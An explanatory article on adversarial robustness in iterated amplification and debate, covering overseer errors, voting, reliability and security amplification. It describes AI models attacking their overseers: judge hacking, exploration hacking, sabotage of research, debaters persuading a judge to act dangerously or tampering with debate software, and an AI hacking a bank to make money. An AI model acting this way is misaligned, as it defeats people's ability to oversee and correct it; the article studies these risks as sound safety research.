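# Adversarial robustness in iterated amplification and debate

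## How amplification and debate supervise AI, and where adversarial inputs come from

Iterated amplification and debate are methods for training AI systems on work that people cannot check directly. Researchers at OpenAI published the first papers on both in 2018. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, describes iterated amplification. A person answers a hard question by handing its parts to copies of an AI model, and a new model then learns to give the same answers as this slow group. *AI safety via debate*, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, describes debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that a true answer is easier to defend than a false one.

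In both methods, an overseer's answers or verdicts supply the training signal, the measure of success from which the AI learns. The overseer may be a person, a model or a group, and in a debate the overseer is the judge. Overseers make mistakes, and how much those mistakes matter depends on whether they turn up by chance or through a search for them. An adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs on which a system fails.

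### Why people need help

Some training signals come from a program, such as one that counts the score in a game of Go. Others come from a person who demonstrates a task or rates an attempt at it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives examples of tasks for which neither source works, such as designing a complicated transit system or managing every detail of a large computer network's security. No single person can do these tasks or judge how well an AI did them. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes its aim as finding training methods that use the growing abilities of AI to help people give accurate signals to superhuman systems.

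A long research report illustrates the difficulty. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that carries out a quantitative social science project and hands over a paper with its code. Suppose the paper runs to a hundred pages and concludes that a job-training programme raised wages. A careful reader can see whether the prose is clear and the tables add up, but good research also has to meet requirements that the request didn't state. Li and colleagues describe an agent that calculates hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then builds its analysis around the most surprising one. The finished paper may not mention the others.

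Checking an AI's work can also take too much time. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that works for twelve hours in a sealed datacentre, does what would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. A reader who redid the work to check it would need those one or two weeks.

Developers can reward an AI for something easier to measure than the quality of its work, such as how satisfied readers say they are. Christiano and colleagues warn that an agent under strong pressure to raise such a score may keep up false appearances or manipulate the people who give the ratings. Amplification and debate are meant to give the overseer enough help to avoid relying on such measures.

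### One round of iterated amplification

H is the person, X is the current model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) is the group of H and several copies of X. The group is asked whether the evidence in the job-training paper supports the conclusion that the programme raised wages.

H breaks this question into smaller ones and puts them to copies of X. H asks the first copy whether the trainees resembled the comparison group. The answer is that they did in age and schooling but had been out of work for longer. So H asks a second copy whether the analysis corrects for time out of work, and a third whether the code does what the text describes. H then weighs the subanswers and answers the original question, without needing to have read the hundred pages. In the scheme of Christiano and colleagues, H can look at small parts of a long document when necessary, and the hope is that the questions get smaller until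 each depends on a few isolated facts.

The next step, distillation, trains one fast model to reproduce the slow group's answers. The group answers many questions, and X learns from these examples to predict the group's answer directly. The improved X then replaces the old one, and the next round begins. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes the group as Amp(M), meaning a person with access to a model M, and describes the procedure as repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M).

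Training can start with an X that answers at random. At first H is in effect working alone, and X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then combine these into slightly better answers, which X learns in turn. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers, because a person could not work through every example. If all goes well, the final X behaves roughly like an enormous team of copies of H. But the division into subquestions only generates training data, so X may reach its answers in a quite different way than the team would.

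OpenAI says the method depends on two assumptions. A person given a piece of a task must be able to identify the smaller pieces that make it up, and a person must be able to do the smallest pieces unaided, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The division need not be efficient, because X can learn from the group as long as the group does a little better than one copy of X.

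A model that learns to imitate H copies H's faults as well as H's skills. If a certain way of presenting a regression table leads H to a wrong conclusion, the model will probably reach the same conclusion, and later rounds will use that model many times.

### One debate

Now let two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate the same question about the same paper.

1. Alice answers that the evidence supports the conclusion.
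2. Bob criticises the answer. The comparison group, he says, came mostly from towns where a factory had just closed, so its wages would have fallen anyway.
3. Alice rebuts the criticism by pointing to a table on page 71 that leaves those towns out and finds nearly the same effect.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The winner receives the reward, and training adjusts both debaters so that they argue more often in ways that win.

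In the original version, both debaters state an answer at the start. They may give the same one, so neither has to defend a false answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, uses a newer version in which Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution. One model plays both roles under different instructions, and each role has reasoning that the opponent and the judge cannot see. The judge is a weaker language model that votes eight times on each exchange. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

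The judge doesn't have to weigh everything in the paper. A full case for or against the conclusion would branch into hundreds of points and counterpoints, but the debaters follow only one branch. Bob picks the point he thinks is weakest, Alice defends it, and the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it, here by looking at a single table. If Alice's answer is wrong, some point in her case must also be wrong, and a good opponent should be able to lead the judge to it. Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They prove that under ideal play even a judge of modest ability can settle very hard problems, but they leave it to experiments to test whether the claim holds for a particular kind of question and judge.

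Amplification and debate give the systems that answer questions different incentives, which matters for attacks. In amplification, an independent copy of X answers each subquestion and has nothing to gain from one overall conclusion or another. In debate, training rewards the answerers for winning. Bob is there to expose Alice's errors, and this reward gives him good reason to do so, but he gets the same reward for a false objection that the judge believes as for a true one.

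### Three sources of adversarial inputs

*Universality and security amplification*, an essay on building secure groups out of fallible members, distinguishes an agent that misbehaves by chance once in a million days from one that meets an "attack", a sequence of messages that makes it stop cooperating. There is a similar difference between a reader who randomly misses a sign error in one paper out of fifty, which is a problem of reliability, and one who approves every paper that cites a certain famous survey, which is a weakness that others can exploit every time.

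An attack may come from an outsider. The contractor that ran the job-training programme would like a favourable verdict and may control some of the documents the overseer reads, so it could word one to mislead. In amplification the damage can spread, because H builds on the subanswers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes how one bad response can corrupt the rest of a tree of questions. Keeping the overseer's design secret gives limited protection, since people have often attacked machine-learning systems without seeing their internals.

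The model under supervision may also be the attacker. It could have picked up aims in training that its developers never intended, and it could understand its situation well enough to treat the overseer as an obstacle. Buhl and colleagues are concerned about an agent that sabotages AI research, for example by producing false results, though they take no position on how likely such aims are. They also describe a subtler form of resistance called exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain high-reward strategies so that training never reinforces them. Bob, for example, might see exactly what is wrong with the job-training paper but never raise that kind of objection, and the judge would then have no misleading text to notice. Irving and colleagues also consider bolder attacks, in which a strong system talks the judge into doing something dangerous or tampers with the debate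 software so that both sides win forever.

Adversarial inputs can arise without anyone intending them, because training is a search for whatever the overseer rewards. If the judge overrates papers with long lists of supplementary checks, a model that happens to pad its papers this way will get more reward. Training will then make the padding more common, and later versions will refine it. The FAR.AI essay notes that the adversary may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. The judge's consistent errors are easier for this process to exploit than random ones, which favour no particular kind of answer. According to Kenton and colleagues, a model trained against an AI judge ordinarily learns to exploit the judge's systematic errors, and its real performance suffers. In a debate, winning the judge's approval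 this way instead of by being right is called judge hacking.

How strongly training pushes a model to exploit its supervisor's mistakes depends on what the training rewards. A model that imitates Amplifyᴴ(X) gains nothing by impressing H, since its target is the answer the group would have given, whereas a debater is trained to win the verdict itself. Christiano and colleagues expect, however, that many important applications of amplification would learn a reward from the group's judgments and then train X to maximise it, in which case X would also gain from the group's mistakes.

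A defense against one source of adversarial inputs can be useless against another. Screening the documents that reach the overseer may stop the contractor, but it does nothing about the padding, which comes from the model whose work the overseer has to read.

### Four meanings of "worst case"

A low average error rate offers little protection against a search for inputs that cause errors, so researchers look for guarantees that hold in the worst case. "Worst case" can mean at least four things, depending on what is allowed to vary.

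The adversarial input may be the question itself. A debate procedure that reaches the right verdict on 999 of every 1,000 questions from some ordinary mix has high average-case reliability, but it could still fail every time on papers about programmes that started in different towns in different years. Anyone who can choose the questions can choose those. A guarantee for every question rules this out. Li and colleagues explicitly separate the two kinds of reliability. An earlier set of debate rules guaranteed honest play on all but a small fraction of questions, and theirs guarantees it on every question.

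The dishonest debater's strategy may vary while the question stays fixed. If the paper's conclusion is false and Alice defends it, a weak guarantee means that Bob can beat any strategy Alice uses, but his winning strategy may depend on hers in complicated ways. A strong guarantee means that Bob has a single strategy that wins with overwhelming probability whatever Alice does. Li and colleagues prove the strong guarantee for their rules and argue that it also makes training more stable. This seems plausible, since Bob can then learn one fixed strategy instead of one that changes with Alice's.

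Neither guarantee covers every message that might mislead the judge. The theory of debate replaces the person with a human-judgment oracle, a fixed function that takes a simple question and returns yes or no. Debaters can influence which question reaches the oracle, but they cannot make it err, because whatever it returns counts as the human judgment. If a cleverly worded sentence about page 71 tricks a real judge into saying yes, the oracle also returns yes. A debate's rules can therefore protect against every strategy the theorem covers and still fail when a sentence misleads a real person. Irving and colleagues suggest keeping statements short. They argue that one short sentence is unlikely to overpower a person's judgment and that the opponent can win by pointing out the attempt. Their argument gives some reason for hope, but they offer no proof.

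A debater's arguments can mislead the judge even when the verdict is right. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who chooses, among the arguments that would win, those that also serve a hidden purpose. For example, Alice might correctly defend the job-training paper but always pick her evidence from towns where one contractor did well. The judge would reach the right verdict on wages but also form a view of the contractor that nobody had debated. In the paper's model, small biases that don't stop the debater from winning can add up, and the information they carry can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

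The last possible source of adversarial inputs is the data that the finished model meets in use. Irving and colleagues note that the debate need not be run after training, and Alice can answer alone. Bob is then absent when she meets a kind of data that never came up in training, and a guarantee about debates does not cover her behaviour. They state that debate is not designed to solve robustness problems and that they expect it to need other methods alongside it. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training the model during use, so that the share of bad outputs stays below a limit. How useful that limit is depends on the stakes. *Low-stakes alignment* is an essay on settings in which no small number of decisions matters much. It allows a system to behave badly for a while when its inputs change, provided that retraining catches up before the damage is large. A mistaken paper on job training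 is low-stakes in this sense because somebody can correct it next year. In a high-stakes setting, one bad decision can do irreversible harm before any retraining.

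## Why voting and cross-checking reduce random errors but not attacks

Iterated amplification answers one question with many calls to a fallible model, so small error rates add up. Suppose that each call fails independently 1% of the time and that a single failure ruins the final answer. Ten calls all succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, so the final answer is wrong about 9.6% of the time. With a hundred calls, it is wrong 63% of the time. The textbook chapter *Iterated Amplification* uses the ten-call example to show how a combination of decisions can be more capable but less reliable than a single one.

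Computer engineers have a standard remedy, which is to run each calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each copy fails with probability p, the majority fails when exactly two copies fail or all three do:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. Over ten steps, the chance of at least one error falls from 9.6% to 0.3%, with three times as much computation.

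At p = 50%, however, voting has no effect on the failure rate, and above 50% it makes failure more likely. Suppose something in the job-training paper makes each copy fail 90% of the time, and the copies that fail all give the same wrong answer. A majority of three then fails 97% of the time, and a majority of nine fails 99.9% of the time.

Cross-checking has the same weakness. Suppose a second copy checks the first copy's answers, and each rejection leads to a new attempt. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, about one accepted answer in 10,000 is wrong. If the paper misleads each copy 90% of the time, the checker rejects most of the few right answers, and 98.8% of the accepted answers are wrong.

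### Three overseers with the same error rate

Very different overseers can have the same average error rate of 1% over many papers. In the table, an attacker picks the paper on which the overseer does worst.

| Overseer | Average failure rate, one copy | Average failure rate, vote of three | Failure rate on the attacker's choice, vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time on every paper | 1% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
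| Fails 90% of the time on one paper in 90, never on the rest | 1% | 1.08% | 97% |
| Always fails on one paper in 100, never on the rest | 1% | 1% | 100% |

Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows how adding votes affects accuracy on questions with two possible answers. As the number of votes grows, the majority answer becomes nearly certain to be right on every input where a single call is right more than half the time, and nearly certain to be wrong where a single call is right less than half the time.

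Liu also gives a quick test of whether voting will help. The tester asks the model each question in a sample twice and compares its answers with the correct ones. If pairs with exactly one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong ones, a vote of three will do better on average than a single call. The first overseer in the table passes easily and the other two don't. But the sample has to contain some of the bad papers. If an overseer fails on only one paper in a million, a sample of a thousand will almost certainly miss it, even though an attacker needs only that one paper.

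When nobody is choosing the inputs, voting can work extremely well. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a small language model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves, and a model that errs on 1% of them would typically go wrong within the first hundred or so. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to separate calls and kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and a single rival has the rest, an answer that needs a lead of k votes is right with probability

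pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote is wrong one time in a thousand, requiring a three-vote lead reduces wrong moves to about one in a billion. The system made every move correctly.

The method depends on the right move being the most likely answer at every step, and on errors not clustering on the same steps. In two separate runs over 10,000 sampled moves, no move was wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these tended to come from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong, and found that this reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. The puzzle also suits voting because the instructions fix the strategy, so each position has one right move and copies that reason correctly will agree.

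### Reliability amplification

Many of an overseer's tasks have no single right answer. In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a form of redundancy for such tasks. According to the Alignment Newsletter by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, the aim is to turn an agent that fails with a small probability ε into one that fails much less often, even if the new agent needs far more time and computing power.

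Christiano treats choosing an agent as drawing one from a hat. The agent behaves well with probability 1 − ε and works against its users with probability ε. The procedure for a single decision has four steps.

1. Draw three agents.
2. Let them discuss the problem, after which each proposes an action.
3. Let each agent approve as many of the three proposals as it likes.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

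If all three agents are good, any of their proposals is acceptable. If two or three are bad, the procedure fails, but the probability of that is only about 3ε², or 3 in 10,000 when ε is 1%. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε. In that case, a random pick would choose the bad agent's proposal a third of the time, which would bring the overall failure rate back to about ε.

The procedure therefore helps only if good agents recognise good proposals reliably enough that, against a lone bad agent, a good agent's proposal wins more than two-thirds of the time. If a good agent's proposal always wins in that case, only the 3ε² term is left. If it wins 90% of the time, a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.33%. Christiano calls a reduction to the order of ε² roughly the best case and thinks a cut by some constant factor is more likely.

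A simple majority vote wouldn't filter out random errors when a question has many good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agent picks among all 100 at random. Three copies will usually give three different answers, and the bad one is as likely to appear as any particular good one, so counting answers can't identify it. Unless the copies with good answers can agree on one of them, the failure rate may never fall below 1%.

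Approval voting works without a unique answer, but the case for its reliability depends on an assumption about the voters. Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) holds that a majority of independent voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) notes that extending the theorem to approval voting requires assuming that voters are more likely to approve the correct option than any incorrect one. A text that makes a bad proposal look better than the good ones breaks that assumption.

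Sequential decisions raise a further difficulty. Suppose three agents have several days to check the job-training paper. One plans to rerun the code, another to rebuild the comparison group from the original records, and the third to look for similar programmes elsewhere. Each proposes a sensible first move, and the group picks the second agent's. Only that agent knows what the move was for, so if that agent fails on the second day, the other two can't carry on. Voting again at every step doesn't help, because the group in effect depends on one agent. Christiano therefore requires that, for any private plan one agent could form, the group can develop a shared plan that works as well, so that the others can continue from it. It would also be enough for any two agents to share a plan, if the third could settle a later dispute between them.

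All of this assumes that the three agents have similar abilities. A much more capable bad agent might talk the other two into its plan. Even if it can't, it can influence which of their two proposals wins and favour the one with a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Good agents of equal ability could offset this by favouring the better proposal, but less able ones wouldn't know which one was better. Since the chance of drawing at least one bad agent is about 3ε, the group could fail more often than one agent alone.

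### The race between capability and reliability

In iterated amplification, voting improves reliability only if it removes more errors than each round adds. Suppose each round combines ten calls and then applies the voting procedure at its best. If an agent fails 1% of the time, the group fails 9.6% of the time, and voting reduces this to 2.6%, which is still worse than the original agent. If the agent fails 0.1% of the time, the group fails 1% of the time, and voting reduces this to 0.03%. The break-even failure rate in this example is roughly one in 300. The system becomes more reliable with every round if the agent starts below that rate, but errors grow until they dominate if it starts above.

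Discussion and voting also take time that the agents could have spent on the problem, so reliability amplification makes the group somewhat less capable. Under the squared reduction this hardly matters for a small enough ε, because the developer can run extra rounds of capability amplification to win back the loss and still come out ahead on reliability. With a reduction by a constant factor, the balance is tighter. Let one round of capability amplification raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′, and let one round of reliability amplification lower capability by Δ and divide the failure rate by R. The combination makes progress on both only if

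Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

If amplification multiplies failures by ten and a vote divides them by three, each round of amplification needs about 2.1 votes to offset it, and those votes must reduce capability by less than the round increased it. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that some procedure would meet this condition.

Training by reward gives some protection against random errors even without voting. If an overseer fails at random 1% of the time and rewards run from 0 to 1, its failures shift the average reward for any action by at most 0.01, so a terrible action still scores badly. Averaging doesn't reduce consistent errors, such as overrating padded papers.

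### A small chance of failure on every input

Shah objected, in the Alignment Newsletter and in a comment on the proposal, that the scheme seems to require a small probability of failure on any given input. On a question where the agent is very likely to fail, the scheme makes failure even more likely, just as voting does when each copy fails 90% of the time.

In Christiano's model, a good agent must behave well on all inputs. An agent that fails on only a few inputs is a separate problem, which security amplification addresses by trying to make those inputs harder to find. Shah then wondered what reliability amplification was for. Shah would expect a particular input to be the cause if an agent turned bad, so if the agent only sees inputs too small to turn it bad, it is hard to say where the probability ε comes from. The interpretation that made most sense to Shah was that ε measures lapses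 in corrigibility (the agent's willingness to accept correction), which might occur on any question. In the next issue, on security amplification, Shah wrote that the same confusion applied.

The objection seems right about the scheme's limits. Several copies of one model have the same weights and read the same text, so they differ only in their random sampling. Voting can average out the errors that sampling causes, but it can't remove an error that the text itself causes in most of the copies.

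Errors of this kind are common on ordinary test questions that nobody designed as attacks. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science problems, taking a majority vote among each model's own repeated answers. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few problems gained a lot. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise found that voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones.

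Replacing the copies with different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers' families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error rates and 71.8% for the best single judge.

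Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli treated the majority label of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But the panel was also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Later studies also found that models make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. This is a problem for amplification, which uses groups of copies that don't differ even in their training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least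 one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, yet their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

An attacker would look for items like the 51 that defeated all of Kohli's judges.

### Difficulty of search as a measure of security

The share of inputs on which an overseer fails is thus a poor guide to its security. Christiano proposes measuring security by how hard it is to find an input on which the overseer behaves badly. The unit might be tries, computing power or weeks of an expert's time.

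An overseer can be less reliable than another but more secure against attack. For example, one judge might approve any paper that cites a particular obscure survey, which only one paper in a million does. Anyone who learns of this weakness can exploit it in a minute by adding the citation. A second judge might fail on one paper in 10,000, with no pattern that anyone can discover. It fails a hundred times as often in ordinary use, but an attacker has to try about 10,000 papers to find one that it gets wrong, and has to be able to tell when it has failed.

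The judge's error rate limits how hard it can be to find an input that fools it, because an attacker can always try inputs at random. Training also gives a model many tries. If one attempt in a million fools the judge and the model makes a million attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one earns an undeserved reward. An error rate that would be harmless for a person reading a few hundred papers a year may be too high for a judge that supplies a training signal.

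The difficulty of finding failures is harder to measure than their frequency, since it depends on who is searching. A capable AI might find in an afternoon an input that a team of people fails to find in a year. Adversarial training, which searches for failures and then trains the model on them, has the same limitation, because a stronger searcher may find kinds of failure that the first search missed. Christiano would be satisfied with a system that withstands adversaries no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. He doesn't ask for protection against every conceivable adversary, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful one could always get in some other way, such as by breaking the system's physical security.

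He does ask for the difficulty to grow quickly. In Shah's summary, making an agent more secure means making catastrophic inputs multiplicatively harder to find. If each round of amplification doubles an attacker's work, twenty rounds multiply it by about a million, whereas adding the original amount of work each time would multiply it by only 21. As with voting, the benefit depends on the starting point. If random inputs already make the first overseer fail often, an attacker has almost no work to do, and doubling it achieves little.

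## The case that splitting up questions makes attacks harder

A vote among copies doesn't help if they have all read the same misleading passage. Christiano's main idea for security amplification, which he proposed in 2016, is to let a group of copies use such a passage without any of them reading the whole of it. Each copy sees only a small piece, or another copy's description of a piece, and an attacker has to get a harmful message past the copies that divide and describe the passage.

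The gains in robustness should build up over several rounds. A group of models that divides up its questions should be somewhat harder to attack than any one member. A new model trained to imitate the group should have fewer weaknesses than the old one, and a group of the new models should have fewer still. The models needn't become more capable for this to work. Christiano hoped developers could eventually let an overseer built this way supply the reward for a very powerful search, since the overseer would have fewer weaknesses for the search to exploit.

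The method would remove only the weaknesses that came from the person. Distillation can introduce new ones, which need a different remedy. Splitting also does not protect an overseer from the model it is training, because distillation already requires an overseer that can tell what that model is doing.

### How meta-execution reads a sentence

Christiano's procedure for splitting up questions is called meta-execution. The agents exchange short text messages that may contain pointers to other messages. An agent can pass a pointer on, or ask about the message it points to, without reading that message.

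Suppose the group has to decide whether a sentence in the paper, "Most trainees who finished the course found better jobs", supports the conclusion that the programme raised wages. The work might go like this.

1. The lead agent receives the message "Does [A] support [B]?", where A points to the sentence and B to the conclusion. It opens neither, and asks a reading agent what A asserts.
2. The reading agent sees only that A is a list of nine words. It divides the list in two and asks other agents what each half could mean.
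3. Those agents divide their halves again, until somebody sees a single word, such as "finished", and can answer questions about it.
4. The answers come back as descriptions. The reading agent reports that, according to A, most members of [C] have property [D]. C points to a description of the trainees who finished, and D to a description of finding a better job.
5. The lead agent asks whether C includes everyone who started the course. The answer is no, so it replies that A gives B only weak support.

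The group has used the meaning of the sentence, but no agent has read it. Each agent also carries out only a small part of the reasoning and never sees the rest.

An agent can only follow a pointer, create a new agent, send a message and read the reply, or finish by answering whoever asked. Nobody can alter a message after it has been sent, and the system keeps a copy of each agent from before each exchange, so a harmful message affects only the later version of the agent that read it. Every move uses part of a fixed budget of perhaps a billion operations, and an agent that asks a question must give up some of its own budget for the answer.

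The procedure is very slow, because the number of ways to divide a text grows exponentially with its length. Repeated rounds reduce this problem, because a group can break a thousand-word message into sentences and give whole sentences to agents trained in the previous round, which learned to handle a sentence as safely as a group that split it into words.

### The argument from complexity

Christiano's argument that the group is harder to attack depends on a measure of how complex a question is.

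1. Let k be the complexity of the simplest attack on one agent. One agent can then safely read any question simpler than k.
2. Suppose the group can split any more complex question into simpler parts, and split those again, until every part is below k.
3. Each agent now reads only safe questions, so each agent behaves well.
4. If a group behaves well whenever all its members do, then an attack that works on one agent no longer works on the group. The simplest attack on the group must be more complex than k.
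5. Distillation produces a single agent that behaves like the group, and the argument starts again with a larger k.

Christiano hopes that each round of splitting will make the simplest attack more complex, until nobody could feasibly find an attack. This is more modest than hoping that splitting works perfectly, in which case one round would remove every attack.

The length of a question is a poor measure of its complexity, since a phrase of three words can be extremely unusual. Christiano instead asks how likely a question is to come up by chance. He imagines a process that picks questions at random in many different ways, none of them malicious. Sometimes it produces a random string, and sometimes it asks about a recent event. If µ(Q) is the chance that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

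k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit halves the probability. A question that comes up about once in a million draws has a complexity of 20 bits. Complexity therefore measures how long a random search would take to find a particular attack.

Half the time, the process picks its question in a special way. It draws a random question, imagines a group answering it, and outputs one of the subquestions. Suppose each question has N subquestions, and a subquestion Q′ could have come from several different parent questions. Then µ(Q′) is at least

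(total probability of all the parents) / 2N

The 2 is there because the process uses this method half the time, and the N is there because it picks one of N subquestions. So Q′ is no more complex than a given parent if that parent accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the total.

With 16 subquestions, 2N is 32, or 2⁵. If Q′ could have come from 32 equally likely parents of 40 bits each, the formula gives it a complexity of at most 40 bits, so it is no more complex than its parent. With 1,024 such parents the limit falls to 35 bits. With only one it rises to 45 bits, and Q′ may be no simpler than its parent. To guarantee that complexity doesn't increase, each subquestion therefore has to omit about 5 bits of information about its parent. "How long had the comparison group been out of work?" omits more than enough, because it could have come up in checking thousands of papers, but a subquestion that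 repeats an attacker's whole argument omits almost nothing.

Christiano was sure that this definition was not the right one and expected a better one to replace it. Under any definition, the condition has to hold for text written to resist splitting, not just for typical text. A contractor could write a justification in which every step refers back to all the others, so that any useful subquestion would have to include most of the argument.

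### A search through 100 million questions

The argument also has to start from an agent that can safely handle the simplest questions. Christiano thought developers could check this by drawing questions at random and looking for one that makes a careful, well-briefed person stop cooperating. Someone who generates a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to produce 100 million. But one attempt can generate many questions, and people need to test only those that look like possible attacks. Christiano also suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random draws.

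He would be surprised if a search of this size found an attack on a careful overseer. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions would contain no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, but he didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear.

If 100 million random draws contain no attack, a tester can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 100 million of what the process produces. If that bound holds, no single attack has a complexity below about 25 bits. The figure of 10³⁰ corresponds to about 100 bits, far more than anyone could test by random sampling.

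William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, calculated how much an agent could read within these limits. An overseer restricted to 10⁸ possible inputs could take in about ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a greyscale image. With 10³⁰ inputs, it could take in about 38 words or 24 pixels. Saunders calls this a low-bandwidth overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer can spend between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever it likes. It is far easier to imagine this version doing useful work, but it is also easier to corrupt. Christiano's case for security depends on the low-bandwidth version, and Saunders warned readers not to support it with intuitions about the high-bandwidth one.

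### Trigger phrases, persuasive arguments and bad intuitions

Christiano considered three kinds of attack and aimed to show that meta-execution might plausibly stop them, though he said he couldn't argue convincingly that it would stop any of them.

In his first example, an agent fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about the weakness, so nobody can filter the phrase out. Under meta-execution, the three words go to different agents, so an attacker can no longer trigger the failure just by writing them. The attacker has to engineer a situation in which an agent is likely to write the phrase in a message, which is hard for an unusual phrase because agents can vary their wording at random. In a long computation the phrase will sometimes turn up anyway, but reliability amplification could deal with these accidents as long as nobody can make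 them likely. Splitting doesn't help an agent that fails at a common phrase such as "one more", and such an agent is too fragile to start from.

This seems to be the easiest of the three cases for meta-execution, because the harm depends on exact wording, which is lost when the text is split up. But a misleading argument can remain convincing however it is worded. Suppose a much more capable AI writes a defense of the job-training paper that would convince the overseer whether or not it was true. To resist it, the group has to split up the evaluation of the argument as well as the text. For example, an agent might use a general rule to judge whether [X] follows from [P] and [Q] without opening any of them.

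Christiano tests whether an evaluation is faulty by asking whether a person who fully understood how it went would still think they should have been persuaded. If the record shows that the overseer accepted a conclusion because the author sounded confident, the conclusion stops being persuasive once somebody reads the record. But an attacker might construct a convincing argument whose evaluation looks sound on review, and whose review also looks sound, and so on at every further level. Christiano calls this a fixed point. If one exists, no number of rounds can make attacking the system harder than finding that argument.

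He couldn't construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that such an argument would count as an attack, since the person would endorse being convinced by it after any amount of reflection. But the argument could still be wrong, whether or not it counts as an attack. If every copy of the model mistakenly believes that a certain statistical correction removes all bias from a comparison group, an argument that relies on the correction will pass every level of review because the reviewers share the mistake.

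The third attack exploits a judgment that a person makes in seconds and can't explain, such as whether two groups of workers are similar enough to compare. Since the judgment has no visible parts, the agents can't split it. If it is badly wrong in certain cases, an attacker can try to make the verdict depend on one of them. Christiano mentions a thought experiment about simulations and torture that might make a person panic and answer irrationally. He suggests changing the argument around the intuition and testing whether the answer holds up. For the two groups of workers, agents could swap the names of the towns or ask the question in reverse. If an intuition passes every such test, Christiano doubts there are good grounds for calling it a weakness. This approach has the same limit as his answer about fixed points, because the agents that design the tests may share the faulty intuition.

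### Skills that people can't divide

Many human skills are hard to break into parts. A fluent translator has learned from long exposure to two languages and can use that knowledge only by looking at a whole sentence. Wei Dai suggested translation as a counterexample when discussing the proposal with Christiano, who agreed. If no agent sees a whole sentence, the translations get worse. After enough rounds, the system may be unable to translate any French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano proposed to split tasks anyway and let the system relearn such skills from outside sources.

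When Dai asked for a worked example, Christiano described how a group might interpret an English sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. The group would try every way of splitting the sentence in two, collect possible meanings for each part, and rate the combinations. This would find the obvious reading. Christiano thought a less obvious reading, about how such children generally behave, would take a much deeper tree and perhaps a search through a large database of similar sentences.

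In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai applies the same objection to helpfulness. A good assistant works out what a request means, what the user would object to, and when to ask, mostly without knowing how. Agents that see only fragments of the request can't use this knowledge, so they take instructions too literally. They may not notice, because recognizing an ambiguous sentence takes skill. Dai's example is an AI told to make some money that hacks into a bank, not knowing the user would think this wrong. Learning helpfulness from people outside the system brings back the original problem, because showing them large pieces of text may corrupt them, and the system won't learn what they know if it shows them only small pieces.

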